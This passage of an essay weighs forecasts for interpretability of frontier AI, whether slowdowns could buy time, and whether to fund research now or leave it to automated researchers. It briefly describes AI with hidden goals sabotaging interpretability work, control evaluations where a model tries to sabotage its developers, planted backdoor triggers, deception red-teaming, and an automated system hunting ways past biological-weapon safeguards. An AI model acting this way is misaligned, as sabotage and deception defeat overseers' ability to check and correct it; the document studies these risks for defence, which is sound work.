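In the same essay, Amodei said that Anthropic was aiming for interpretability that "can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. This target is earlier than his forecast, but the two are compatible. Detecting most problems is easier than building what he describes as a true MRI for AI, and a company can aim for something it doesn't expect to achieve.

In February 2026 Anthropic set a more modest goal in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals with target dates. The goal, preserved in Anthropic's *Previous goals*, was to use interpretability in its safety assessments by 1 October 2026 in a way that produced "meaningful signal beyond behavioral methods alone". Anthropic had high confidence in the rest of the goal but only moderate confidence in the interpretability parts, partly because it might not have time to study a new model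 with these techniques before release.

On 19 October Anthropic retired the goal. It reported that interpretability had become an important part of its assessments and that all its recent system cards included evidence from it. However, Anthropic didn't say in its update whether this evidence had revealed anything that behavioural tests missed. The experiment that made Claude Sonnet 4.5 less aware of being tested is a good example of what such evidence can add. Anthropic also admitted that it had tested its safety arguments on deliberately misaligned models less than it had intended.

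Those tests could give a detection rate, and without one nobody can say how close the 2027 goal is. If Anthropic planted 100 different problems in models and its interpretability team found 80, people could start to judge whether the tools detect "most" problems, though planted problems may be easier to find than natural ones.

Anthropic set no new dated goal for interpretability, but this doesn't prove that it has abandoned the 2027 goal, because it is still considering which goals are most useful for alignment. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) reports that Amodei admitted in September 2026 that Anthropic still understands only a tiny fraction of what happens inside its models. Reliable detection might not require understanding much more, but it would at least require knowing which fraction matters.

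### Forecasts that measure other things

Few other people have published dated forecasts of interpretability, and their standards of success vary widely. On Manifold, a site where people bet on future events, the market *What percentage of mechanistic interpretability is solved for GPT-2?* closes in 2055 and stood at 33 percent in April 2026. Success requires researchers to agree that they understand most of GPT-2's internal computations, well enough to explain and predict its behaviour from its parts.

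Very few people had traded in this market. Its title also doesn't make clear whether 33 percent is the chance of success or the share of GPT-2 that traders expect researchers to understand. So the number means little, but the standard is useful for comparison. Someone could doubt that researchers will meet it for an old, small model by 2055 and still, without contradiction, expect Amodei's check-up for frontier models by 2035, because the check-up doesn't require explaining most of the model.

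Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, set a different test on Manifold, with a deadline at the end of 2026. To pass, someone must find a single pattern in a language model that would have been unfamiliar to AI and cognitive science in 2006, and Yudkowsky is the judge. He doesn't count a stored fact such as "the Eiffel Tower is in France", because old symbolic AI programs could represent facts like that. He points out that the researchers who located this fact had not explained how the model gives directions to the tower. One discovery could pass the test even if the rest of the model stayed opaque. Researchers could also learn to detect every dangerous problem and still fail the test, if models contained only familiar patterns.

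Some forecasts measure activity instead of understanding. In December 2022 Neel Nanda published a list of 200 open problems in mechanistic interpretability. Manifold's *By 2025, percent of 200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability solved?* (2023) ended at 14 percent, up from 6 percent when the market opened. A problem counted as solved once the list showed that anyone had worked on it. On the forecasting site Metaculus, *How many e-prints on AI Safety, Interpretability or Explainability will be published* (MetaculusOutlooks) covers papers from 2021 to 2026, and the median forecast in October 2024 was about 7,000. The number of papers doesn't measure whether anyone can detect a deceptive model.

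Thane Ruthenis gives more specific dates for his readable world model, but they cover only the theory, which he would still have to turn into a working system. None of these forecasts is a good check on Amodei's. Amodei's remains the main dated estimate of when people could reliably examine a frontier model, and he heads a company that builds such models.

### How soon could AI do the research?

In its roadmap, Anthropic says it is plausible that, as soon as early 2027, its systems could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields including AI. This is the earliest date the company considers plausible, not its central forecast.

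Amodei's own forecasts extend much further. In January 2026 he thought world-transforming AI could be two years away, according to Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI’s fast-coming changes*. In a podcast interview soon afterwards, he put the chance of the "country of geniuses" within ten years at 90 percent. *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, by the blogger thezvi, summarises him as expecting it within a few years, possibly in 2026. So the plausible range runs from early 2027 into the mid-2030s. If very powerful AI arrives near the end of that range, interpretability could be ready in time even if research doesn't speed up.

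Recent measurements make the later dates look less likely, although they come from Anthropic itself. The share of the company's research that Claude leads rose steeply during 2026. In October, Anthropic also reported on an automated system that looks for ways past its safeguards against biological weapons. It compared the system with outsiders it had paid to do the same thing, using eight questions and three generations of safeguards. The system matched or beat the best human submission in all 24 combinations. It took one or two days, while the human contests had lasted weeks to months.

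That large speedup came on a task where a machine can score each attempt. Interpretability has fewer such tasks, so its researchers may get less help from AI than capability researchers do.

### A simple model of the race

A toy model, with growth rates invented for illustration, shows how much the timeline depends on research getting faster. Suppose the remaining work would take $W=7.5$ years if research continued at today's pace, which is the middle of Amodei's range.

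Now suppose that research speed grows continuously and doubles every $d$ years. After $t$ years it is $2^{t/d}$ times today's speed, so the work completed by time $T$ is

$$\int_0^T 2^{t/d}\,dt=\frac{d\,(2^{T/d}-1)}{\ln 2}.$$

Setting this equal to $W$ gives

$$T=d\,\log_2\!\left(1+\frac{W\ln 2}{d}\right).$$

If speed doubles every year, then $d=1$ and $T=\log_2(6.2)\approx2.6$ years. Starting from December 2026, interpretability would be ready in mid-2029, still more than two years after Anthropic's earliest date for automated research.

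Some research steps have to happen in order and can't be sped up. A new model takes time to train, and nobody could have used sparse autoencoders to undo superposition before someone thought of superposition. If 30 percent of the work is like this, that part takes $0.3\times7.5=2.25$ years however fast the rest goes. With research speed doubling throughout, the whole job would take about 3.1 years if these steps all come first and about 4.5 years if they all come last.

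| Assumptions | Years until ready |
|---|---|
| Constant speed | 7.5 |
| Speed doubles every year | 2.6 |
| Speed doubles every three years | 4.4 |
| Speed doubles every year, but twice as much work remains | 3.5 |
| Speed doubles every year, but 30 percent of the work stays at today's pace | At least 2.25, and 3.1 to 4.5 if the slow steps all come first or last |
| Speed doubles every year, and the total work needed doubles every two years | 4.9 |
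| Speed and the total work needed both double every year | Never |

If research speed doubles every year, the estimate of how much work remains has little effect on when interpretability matures, and the doubling time matters more. Twice as much work adds less than a year, because researchers do most of the work at the end, when they are fastest.

The most important assumption is that the amount of work stays fixed. That would hold if the aim were to explain a model from 2026, but people will want to examine the newest model, which may take more work to explain than the one before it. If the work grows as fast as research speed, interpretability never catches up. Nobody has good measurements of how fast the work grows. It may grow more slowly for detection than for look-up, because a larger model has more parts to look up but not necessarily more kinds of dangerous problem to detect.

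The model may also be too optimistic about speed. Amodei's forecast assumed interpretability would continue "on its current trajectory", which could already include some acceleration. If so, the model counts that acceleration twice.

AI that accelerates interpretability also accelerates the development of more powerful AI, so it would be a mistake to combine the fastest forecast for interpretability with the slowest one for capability. If AI could fully automate research in 2027, interpretability might advance much faster than in the table, but the systems doing the research would already be powerful enough to need examining.

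### Could slowing down buy enough time?

Amodei's 2025 essay suggested that well-enforced controls on chip exports could give democracies a one- or two-year lead over China, and that they could use some of it to work on interpretability before building the most powerful systems. On his own dates, this would fall slightly short even in the best case. If very powerful AI were due at the end of 2027 and democracies delayed it by two years, it would still arrive a few months before April 2030, the early end of his range for mature interpretability. The plan therefore needs either slower AI progress or faster interpretability research than he forecast. Amodei would reply that the race isn't all-or-nothing, because each advance in interpretability makes it easier to find problems.

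In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei called on companies to slow the improvement of AI capabilities, though not to halt training. He thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong if companies used it to advance alignment. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* lists interpretability among the work he wanted companies to do in that time.

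He also explained that he had seen little sense in the pause others proposed in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak to deceive or manipulate people in any significant way, so researchers could not have learned much about those dangers from them. This argument is more convincing for the study of deception than for interpretability as a whole. Researchers learned about superposition from weak models, and the idea still applies to strong ones.

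The toy model gives another reason to prefer a later slowdown. If companies held AI at today's level for a year, interpretability researchers would complete one year of work at today's pace. If companies waited until research speed had doubled twice, a one-year hold would give researchers four years' worth of work, and a two-year hold would cover the whole 7.5 years. But nobody knows exactly when AI will become dangerous, so a company that waits for the most productive moment may wait too long.

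Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), he argues that getting the risk very low will take many years of slowdown. He doesn't think researchers are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI, even with AI speeding up the work. His standard is much more demanding than a reliable check-up, so he and Amodei disagree partly about how much researchers have to achieve in the extra time. But he notes that the US lead over China is far too short for the US to slow down for long on its own, and that a longer slowdown would probably require an international agreement.

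The measures that Amodei has actually proposed would gain much less than a year. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called for a speed limit on AI that improves AI. For perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, developers could not use a significantly more capable model to improve the capabilities of future ones. Lifland's project estimated how far this and two smaller measures would push back full automation of AI research:

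- The 60 to 90 day waiting period would delay it by about two months, if it started in January 2027 and applied to every improvement in the models.
- A 14-day waiting period, which Anthropic has agreed to try, would delay it by about two weeks if the company kept it up throughout.
- A six-week delay to one large training run would push back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because all the other research would continue. Lifland thinks this slightly underestimates the effect.

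These are medians from a model with very wide uncertainty. The waiting period may help interpretability more than an ordinary two-month delay would, because it restricts only work on capabilities and so would directly change the relative speeds of the two kinds of research. For up to 90 days, researchers could use the newest model to study AI systems, but nobody could use it to build better ones. This distinction would be hard to enforce, since a discovery about how models work can also help people improve them.

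Outsiders would also have to check that companies kept to the limits. Amodei wants independent evaluators to work inside each company with access similar to an employee's. In December 2026, thezvi wrote in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that companies had let evaluators in but withheld some of the access they had promised, partly to protect trade secrets. He also complained that Amodei doesn't explain why he believes AI can be built safely at all, the assumption that makes a short slowdown look sufficient.

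Governments have been unenthusiastic as well. The newsletter writer Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Donald Trump rejected the slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins". *Global Times*, a Chinese newspaper, called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI development. Some critics regarded the proposal as marketing before Anthropic's sale of shares. That would be a reason to distrust Amodei's motives, but it doesn't affect whether interpretability needs more time.

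Elon Musk endorsed Amodei's call but doubted that research would slow. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he thought companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would do little about risks from models that companies use internally, including models that help build their successors. But it would give interpretability researchers more time to examine each new model before its release, which would address the practical problem Anthropic identified in its roadmap.

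## Should interpretability be funded now or left to automated researchers?

A slowdown could help interpretability catch up, and so could funding more research now. That money might be wasted if automated researchers arrive within a few years and can repeat in weeks what took people years. But if they need people to tell them what to study and to check the results, research done now could be unusually valuable.

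### The argument for postponing

The argument against funding fundamental interpretability now is based on short timelines, the expectation that AI will be able to automate AI research within a few years. Human researchers would need many years, perhaps decades, to fully understand a frontier model, so on this view they won't finish in time, and the money would do more good in safety work that produces results sooner. Proponents usually suggest tests for dangerous capabilities, governance, and AI control (safeguards designed to work even if a model tries to evade them).

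If a research programme needs 20 years and AI starts to automate research after three, the programme will be 15 percent complete at that point, and a partial explanation may not protect anyone. A monitoring tool that took one year to build would already have been in use for two years.

This argument is much weaker against pragmatic interpretability, which already produces usable results such as probes for harmful requests. The dispute is mostly about basic research with no immediate use.

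### Heimersheim's reply

Stefan Heimersheim, an interpretability researcher who previously worked at FAR.AI and Apollo Research, replied in June 2025 that the argument leaves out the reason timelines would be short. AI would have automated AI research, and the same automation could fit decades of interpretability research into months or years. He expects interpretability to be about as easy to automate as other AI research, or easier because it depends less on hardware. If interpretability and capabilities speed up by a similar factor, short timelines alone don't make interpretability less useful.

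However, speeding up both kinds of research equally doesn't change which finishes first. Suppose that at today's pace interpretability needs 20 more years and dangerous capabilities need 10. If automation makes both ten times faster, interpretability takes two years and dangerous capabilities take one. Interpretability still arrives too late, though by one year instead of ten. So the reply removes a reason for giving up on interpretability, but it doesn't show that interpretability is likely to succeed.

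Heimersheim accepts that control, evaluations and governance become more important when time is short. He also limits his argument to new basic ideas, such as theories of how a network can carry out more computations than it has neurons, and doesn't extend it to larger versions of existing methods such as sparse autoencoders.

Vladimir Nesov had published a more general version of the argument in April 2025, in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*. He argued that even a hopelessly incomplete research agenda can direct a future AI system towards a problem. Without one, people would have to rely more on the AI's own judgement about what to study. Nesov mainly had in mind abstract theories of agents and decisions, and thought interpretability of language models was more likely to be useful soon in any case.

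### Would interpretability speed up as much as capabilities?

*Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* puts rough numbers on Heimersheim's assumption. It rates ten research areas from 1 to 10 on seven factors that make automation easier. Interpretability has a weighted average of 5.5, compared with a mean of 6.5 for five areas of capabilities research. The author expects AI to make most capabilities research ten times faster before it does the same for safety research.

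Heimersheim seems to be right about hardware. Interpretability scores 7.9 on how little an area depends on computing power, compared with an average of 4.5 for the capabilities areas. But it scores 3.9 on quality of feedback, or how easily researchers can tell whether they have succeeded, compared with 7.5 for capabilities.

If interpretability had feedback as good as the capabilities average, its overall score would rise from 5.5 to 6.6, moving it from below the capabilities average to slightly above it. Better tests of explanations might therefore do more than additional explanations to make Heimersheim's assumption true.

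These scores are very rough. They combine one person's judgements, made after about a week's work, with ratings from three AI systems, and the author asks readers to take the conclusions lightly. A one-point gap could mean a delay of months or years, because the scores don't measure speed.

A commenter expected capabilities researchers to run into feedback problems too. Once AI can do most tasks that take a week, testing a new model on difficult tasks will take at least a week, while many alignment experiments could still use tasks of minutes or hours. The author deferred to the commenter on this but still thought capabilities research had better feedback. Automation could therefore speed up interpretability as much as capabilities research, but assuming so looks optimistic unless interpretability gets better tests first.

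### What people would still have to supply

Replies to Heimersheim raised the separate problem that only the AI systems would get decades of extra research time, while people would still have months or years. People would struggle to follow the AI's discoveries and would depend on its advice about how to think about them.

One possible reason to fund interpretability research early is that people need to understand the subject fairly well to set good questions for automated researchers. They can't acquire that understanding as fast as machines can do research. For example, someone who has never heard of superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has neurons, might ask an automated researcher to label every neuron when it would be better to ask for features.

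But automated researchers might reinvent the earlier work very quickly. In that case, the outcome would depend on whether people can set up and supervise the automated process, and a half-finished theory from 2026 would contribute little. The value of early research depends largely on whether it helps people supervise AI or get useful work out of fairly weak AI systems, and nobody knows yet whether it does.

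The first AI systems able to do interpretability research might also sabotage it, since a model with hidden goals has a reason to do poor work on methods that would reveal them. Cheap safeguards against sabotage are therefore relatively more valuable when timelines are short, partly because all later research depends on them.

One commenter replying to Heimersheim was tempted to give research that depends entirely on a massive speed-up about a third as much priority if timelines are under three years as if they are over ten. Charbel-Raphaël, commenting on Nesov's post, thought short timelines make long-term research about ten times less useful. That larger discount doesn't apply straightforwardly to interpretability, because Charbel-Raphaël listed interpretability among the more practical work that deserved the time instead.

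Neither number is more than an informed guess. But a funder who is unsure about timelines can see how much the choice between them matters. Let $q$ be the probability of short timelines and $m$ the discount if they are short. Compared with its value under long timelines, the research is worth

$$(1-q)+\frac{q}{m}.$$

At $q=0.5$, a threefold discount leaves 67 percent of the value and a tenfold discount leaves 55 percent. At $q=0.9$, they leave 40 and 19 percent. The choice of discount therefore matters much only to a funder who is confident that timelines are short.

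Charbel-Raphaël also warned that handing flawed ideas to future AI systems could entrench those ideas, and that researchers have an obvious motive to believe their long-term work will still matter. Both warnings are fair. On the first, an automated programme started in 2024 might have spent enormous resources on improving sparse autoencoders.

### Will anyone tell the machines to do it?

An unfinished research agenda is useful only if somebody later devotes computing power to it. Nikola Jurkovic, another commenter on Nesov's post, argued that the leaders of AI companies will probably decide what their automated researchers study. He said researchers should therefore make the case for their direction now, or the companies will ignore it later. He also advised them to build the credentials and contacts needed to get hired to supervise AI agents, and to delay projects that need a lot of engineering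 until AI makes the engineering easy.

John Wentworth disagreed about the companies. He expected at least one of them to keep selling access to nearly the best models, so outsiders could run their own automated research without anyone's permission. They would need skill at using AI researchers. Lucas Teixeira replied that companies have far more computing power and would use much of it for their own research. Thane Ruthenis, whose readable world model depends on this kind of outside research, added that a company might stop selling its best models once they became very useful for cyberattacks. If progress were fast, even a 90-day delay in access could leave outsiders with much weaker models.

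Funders who accept Wentworth's view have reason to reserve money for independent researchers to spend on using AI, while those who accept Jurkovic's have reason to pay for work that will persuade companies, such as a convincing demonstration on a real model. Interpretability is better placed to persuade companies than more abstract safety theory, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already employ people who work on it.

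### What one extra year of work would buy

The toy model of the race can put a rough value on early research. It assumed that 7.5 years of work remain at today's pace and that research speed doubles every $d$ years, so that interpretability matures after $T$ years. If people did slightly more of the work now, the reduction in $T$ per year of work would be

$$\frac{dT}{dW}=2^{-T/d},$$

where $W$ is the work remaining. This is one divided by the speed of research at the finish. With speed doubling every year, the finish comes after 2.6 years, when research is about 6.2 times as fast as today. One year of today's work would take only about two months at that speed, so doing it now brings success forward by about two months.

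The gain is larger for work that AI can't speed up. In the version of the model where 30 percent of the work stays at today's pace, an extra year on that part can save a whole year:

| Assumptions | Years until ready | Months gained from one extra year of work now |
|---|---|---|
| Constant speed | 7.5 | 12 |
| Speed doubles every three years | 4.4 | 4.6 |
| Speed doubles every year | 2.6 | 2 |
| Speed doubles every year, 30 percent of the work can't be sped up, and the extra year goes to that part | 3.1 to 4.5 | 6 to 12 |
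| The same, but the extra year goes to the rest of the work | 3.1 to 4.5 | 1.5 to 3 |
| Speed doubles every year, and the total work needed doubles every two years | 4.9 | Less than 1 |

The growth rates are still invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on the exact numbers. The more AI speeds up research, the less it helps to do ordinary research early and the more it helps to start the slow steps early.

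An "extra year of work" here means a year of the whole field's output, which is far more than most funders can buy. If the field had 200 equally productive researchers, one more person for a year would bring success forward by only seven or eight hours in the case where speed doubles every year. But the length of a slow step doesn't depend much on how many people the field has. If a necessary step takes a year and nobody has begun it, a small grant to start it now could in principle save most of a year.

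Some steps are clearly slow, such as training people to judge interpretability research well, negotiating access to a company's models, and observing how a model's behaviour changes over months of real use. Inventing new concepts is harder to classify. It has been slow so far, but it will become fast if AI turns out to be good at it.

The last row of the table suggests that projects to slow the growth in work could also be valuable. If newer models keep requiring more work, finishing some of today's work early makes interpretability ready less than a month sooner. If a new method made the total work double every three years instead of every two, interpretability would be ready after 3.7 years instead of 4.9. A method that takes barely more work on larger models could therefore be much more valuable than a thorough explanation of one current model.

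Saving time on interpretability matters only if powerful AI would otherwise have arrived first, so early research helps most when the two are likely to arrive at about the same time. Suppose powerful AI has a 20 percent chance per year of arriving around the time interpretability is nearly ready. Saving two months then raises the chance that interpretability is ready in time by about 3 percentage points, and saving a year raises it by 20. If powerful AI is certain to arrive in 2027, saving two months in 2029 achieves nothing. This is the strongest part of the argument for postponing, and it still holds if the speed-up is equal.

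### Should funders save their money?

A funder doesn't have to choose between interpretability and other safety work today, because it can save the money for later. In the toy model, the same salary buys twice as much research after one year and four times as much after two. Investment returns would add a little more. For ordinary research, it would therefore be best to spend late, but early enough for the results to be useful. This agrees with Jurkovic's advice about engineering.

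Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) reaches a related conclusion about AI safety in general. It compares how much good the same effort would do if AI research were fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. Within a range of two to ten years, skilled people who can start immediately probably do the most to reduce the risk of an AI takeover if timelines are near the short end. Money probably does the most near the long end, because starting organisations and training staff takes time. A slower transition could also give funders a long period to pay for AI workers, whose numbers might be much easier to increase than those of human staff.

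Forethought also estimates that a future without an AI takeover would be 30 to 50 percent more valuable if automation came in 2035 instead of 2027, mainly because a very fast transition makes an extreme concentration of power more likely. At 50 percent, a project would have to cut takeover risk by 1.5 percentage points in the 2027 case to do as much good as a one-point cut in the 2035 case. Forethought presents this as a rough note, and the figures rest on debatable judgements about which futures are good.

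Waiting is risky as well. A funder who saves everything for the final year may find no good projects to fund because nobody trained the people or built the tools. Forethought thinks tens of billions of dollars would be hard to spend usefully on short timelines. The price of AI labour could also rise if every company wanted it at once. So it makes sense to save money for work that AI will make cheap, but to spend now on the people and tools that work will need.

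### What each view favours

Which projects to fund depends on how large the remaining barriers are and how soon AI can do most of the research. The table gives the priorities that seem to follow for someone whose aim is to make powerful AI safe:

| Barriers | Automation | Fund first | Fund less, or later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Soon | Tools for checking AI-run research | Large-scale engineering, until AI makes it cheap |
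| Small | Late | Large-scale engineering, and training people to do it | Speculative theory |
| Large | Soon | Other safety work and checking tools, with a modest amount of basic theory | Large-scale engineering, and long training programmes |
| Large | Late | Basic theory, and training of people | Large-scale use of methods that may not last |

Heimersheim and the people who want to postpone disagree most about the third row. If the missing ideas are hard to find and little time remains, human researchers probably won't find them all. Heimersheim would still support basic theory because automated researchers could finish it. Someone who expects AI to rediscover everything would put nearly all the money into other safety work. Modest funding for theory is a compromise, and it makes most sense for theory that helps people ask questions or recognise a wrong answer.

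Heimersheim's recent work illustrates what such theory involves. He wants to find the features a model really uses by slightly changing its activations in many directions and seeing which directions the model is especially sensitive to. The resulting number is 2 if the model responds to the tested directions as it does to any others. His group measured about 2.3 for directions that researchers already suspected were features, but toy models led him to expect a higher number for the true features.

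Heimersheim reports that a brute-force search for the directions with the highest score finds pathological directions instead of features. An automated research programme given this score would probably have exploited it. Someone first has to work out a better score, which is a good example of basic research that should come before automation.

Because methods like this rely on mathematical structure in the network, Heimersheim also expects them to carry over to new models better than methods that start from a list of human concepts. He sees no reason why that structure should change just because a larger model learns concepts that people don't have. If a method worked on four successive generations of models, he thinks it would be unlikely to fail suddenly on the fifth. But he expects analysing complete circuits to get gradually harder as models grow. By the toy model's reasoning, this favours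 methods that list the active features over methods that trace every connection.

Tools for checking appear in both rows where automation comes soon, and they would be useful in the other rows too. They include Tan's AI reviewer, sets of models with known hidden problems, and tests on which an AI researcher can't score well by guessing. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* adds that researchers could prepare with few resources by writing detailed project proposals for AI to carry out, publishing their failed experiments, and making their software easy for AI agents to use. The author admits that some of this could also speed up capabilities research.

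The value of training depends on who the students are. A programme for high-school students may not produce a researcher for ten years, so it makes more sense if automation comes late. A neuroscientist or an experienced programmer could learn enough to be useful much sooner. Heimersheim mentors on Pivotal, a nine-week research fellowship, and encourages postdoctoral researchers from other fields to apply even if they have little interpretability experience. Short programmes like this make sense even if automation comes soon, since the graduates could help supervise the automated researchers.

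Researchers also can't always switch to whatever a funder considers most important. Someone who enjoys interpretability, and gets quick feedback from experiments, may do excellent work there and poor work on governance. Moving a grant from interpretability to control therefore doesn't necessarily move an equal amount of talent. This is a good reason not to push existing interpretability researchers out of the field, but a weaker reason to draw in new ones, who haven't yet chosen a field.

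### What funders say they want

Several organisations' published priorities lean towards detecting problems in current models. Open Philanthropy (2025), a grant-maker, listed 21 areas of technical safety research it wanted to support and marked its favourites. One is control evaluations, in which one team makes an AI try to sabotage its developers while another team tries to get useful work from it or catch the sabotage. Others are finding inputs that make models competently pursue forbidden goals, detecting deliberately planted triggers for bad behaviour, and developing new ways to make models follow safety rules in the worst case.

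These areas are mostly "other safety work" in the table, but some leave room for interpretability. Open Philanthropy wants models to follow safety rules more reliably, and is interested in methods that search a model's internal activity for states that cause harmful behaviour, instead of searching through possible prompts. The search may find states that no real prompt would produce, so one project Open Philanthropy suggests would use sparse autoencoders to keep the search to realistic states. This is pragmatic interpretability, since a partial description of the activity might be enough.

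Google DeepMind's team similarly thinks that more researchers who share its goals, in universities as well as companies, should take a pragmatic approach.

Schmidt Sciences' *AI Interpretability* describes a programme for universities and non-profit organisations that concentrates on deception, including models that knowingly give users harmful advice. It sets red teams against blue teams, which have to detect deceptive behaviour without knowing in advance what it is, so they can't train a probe on examples of the planted problem. The competition could provide better feedback by showing how often interpretability tools detect unknown problems, which is the kind of evidence Anthropic would need to judge its 2027 goal. Automated researchers could later attempt the same tests.

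Proposals to the US government put more weight on basic research and shared resources. The Federation of American Scientists memo makes three recommendations:

- The government should name interpretability a strategic priority in its national plan for AI research, and Congress should support it through measures such as grants, prizes and tax credits.
- Federal agencies should sign research agreements with AI companies and interpretability groups, look for weaknesses in systems used for national security, and try to fix them with interpretability tools.
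- Agencies that buy AI for high-stakes uses should prefer more interpretable systems, for example by counting a lack of understanding as part of a system's cost.

The first option would mostly help if automated researchers arrive late, because national plans set priorities for three to five years and Congress must then approve the money. The second could produce results sooner. The third would give companies a commercial reason to build interpretable systems, but it requires a way to rank them, which the memo concedes is difficult at present. A poor ranking might reward a company for attaching plausible explanations to an opaque model.

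In *AI Dominance Requires Interpretability and Standards for Transparency and Security* (2025), Bau, McGrath and colleagues ask for sustained funding of shared infrastructure, a federal working group on standards, and dedicated computing power. Their main example is the National Deep Inference Fabric, a system that lets outside researchers study and alter a model's computation as it runs, but not copy its weights. They complain that research on how reasoning models work had concentrated on a Chinese model, DeepSeek R1, because OpenAI gave outsiders no such access.

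Access of this kind is a good candidate for early funding because companies, researchers and security experts all have to agree on the rules, and faster AI won't necessarily make them agree faster. It would also partly address Ruthenis's worry about companies that stop selling their best models. Bau and colleagues, who proposed it, have a stake in it, since they include the director of the National Deep Inference Fabric and a co-founder of Goodfire. Their claim that, with the right tools, no "cognitive mystery" is beyond reach also goes further than the evidence supports.

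Ruthenis's own project belongs in the row for large barriers. He can't offer a funder any measure of progress, so a programme that judges work by practical tests would have trouble supporting it. Small grants suit work like this because the funder can lose the whole amount without much harm. If he is right that people could complete the theory by 2028, completing it would also be a slow step that somebody needs to take before AI can do the rest.

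### What the published figures leave out

Funding amounts are much harder to compare than priorities. The Federation of American Scientists memo, Schmidt Sciences' description of its programme and the proposal by Bau and colleagues give no sums. Investors put $150 million into Goodfire, but the company also sells products, so the money can't all count as spending on safety research. A meaningful total would also have to include salaries and computing power inside the AI companies, where a single experiment on a frontier model could cost more than a small grant.

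Even a reliable total for interpretability funding wouldn't show what the next million dollars would achieve. If teams mostly lack experienced people, more money may only raise salaries. If they lack computing power or access to models, it could pay for experiments they can't run now. Funders could learn a lot by asking applicants which of these limits their work, and what they would do differently if AI made their engineering ten times cheaper next year.

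Expert opinion doesn't settle the question either. The people who have debated postponement are a small, self-selected group in online discussions, and several of them work on the research they are evaluating. Their estimates of a threefold or tenfold discount can help explore the consequences of a view, but they don't show what most researchers believe. A better survey would ask about specific projects under specific dates for automation, because someone who wants to postpone a complete explanation of a frontier model might still want to fund hidden tests of deception this year.
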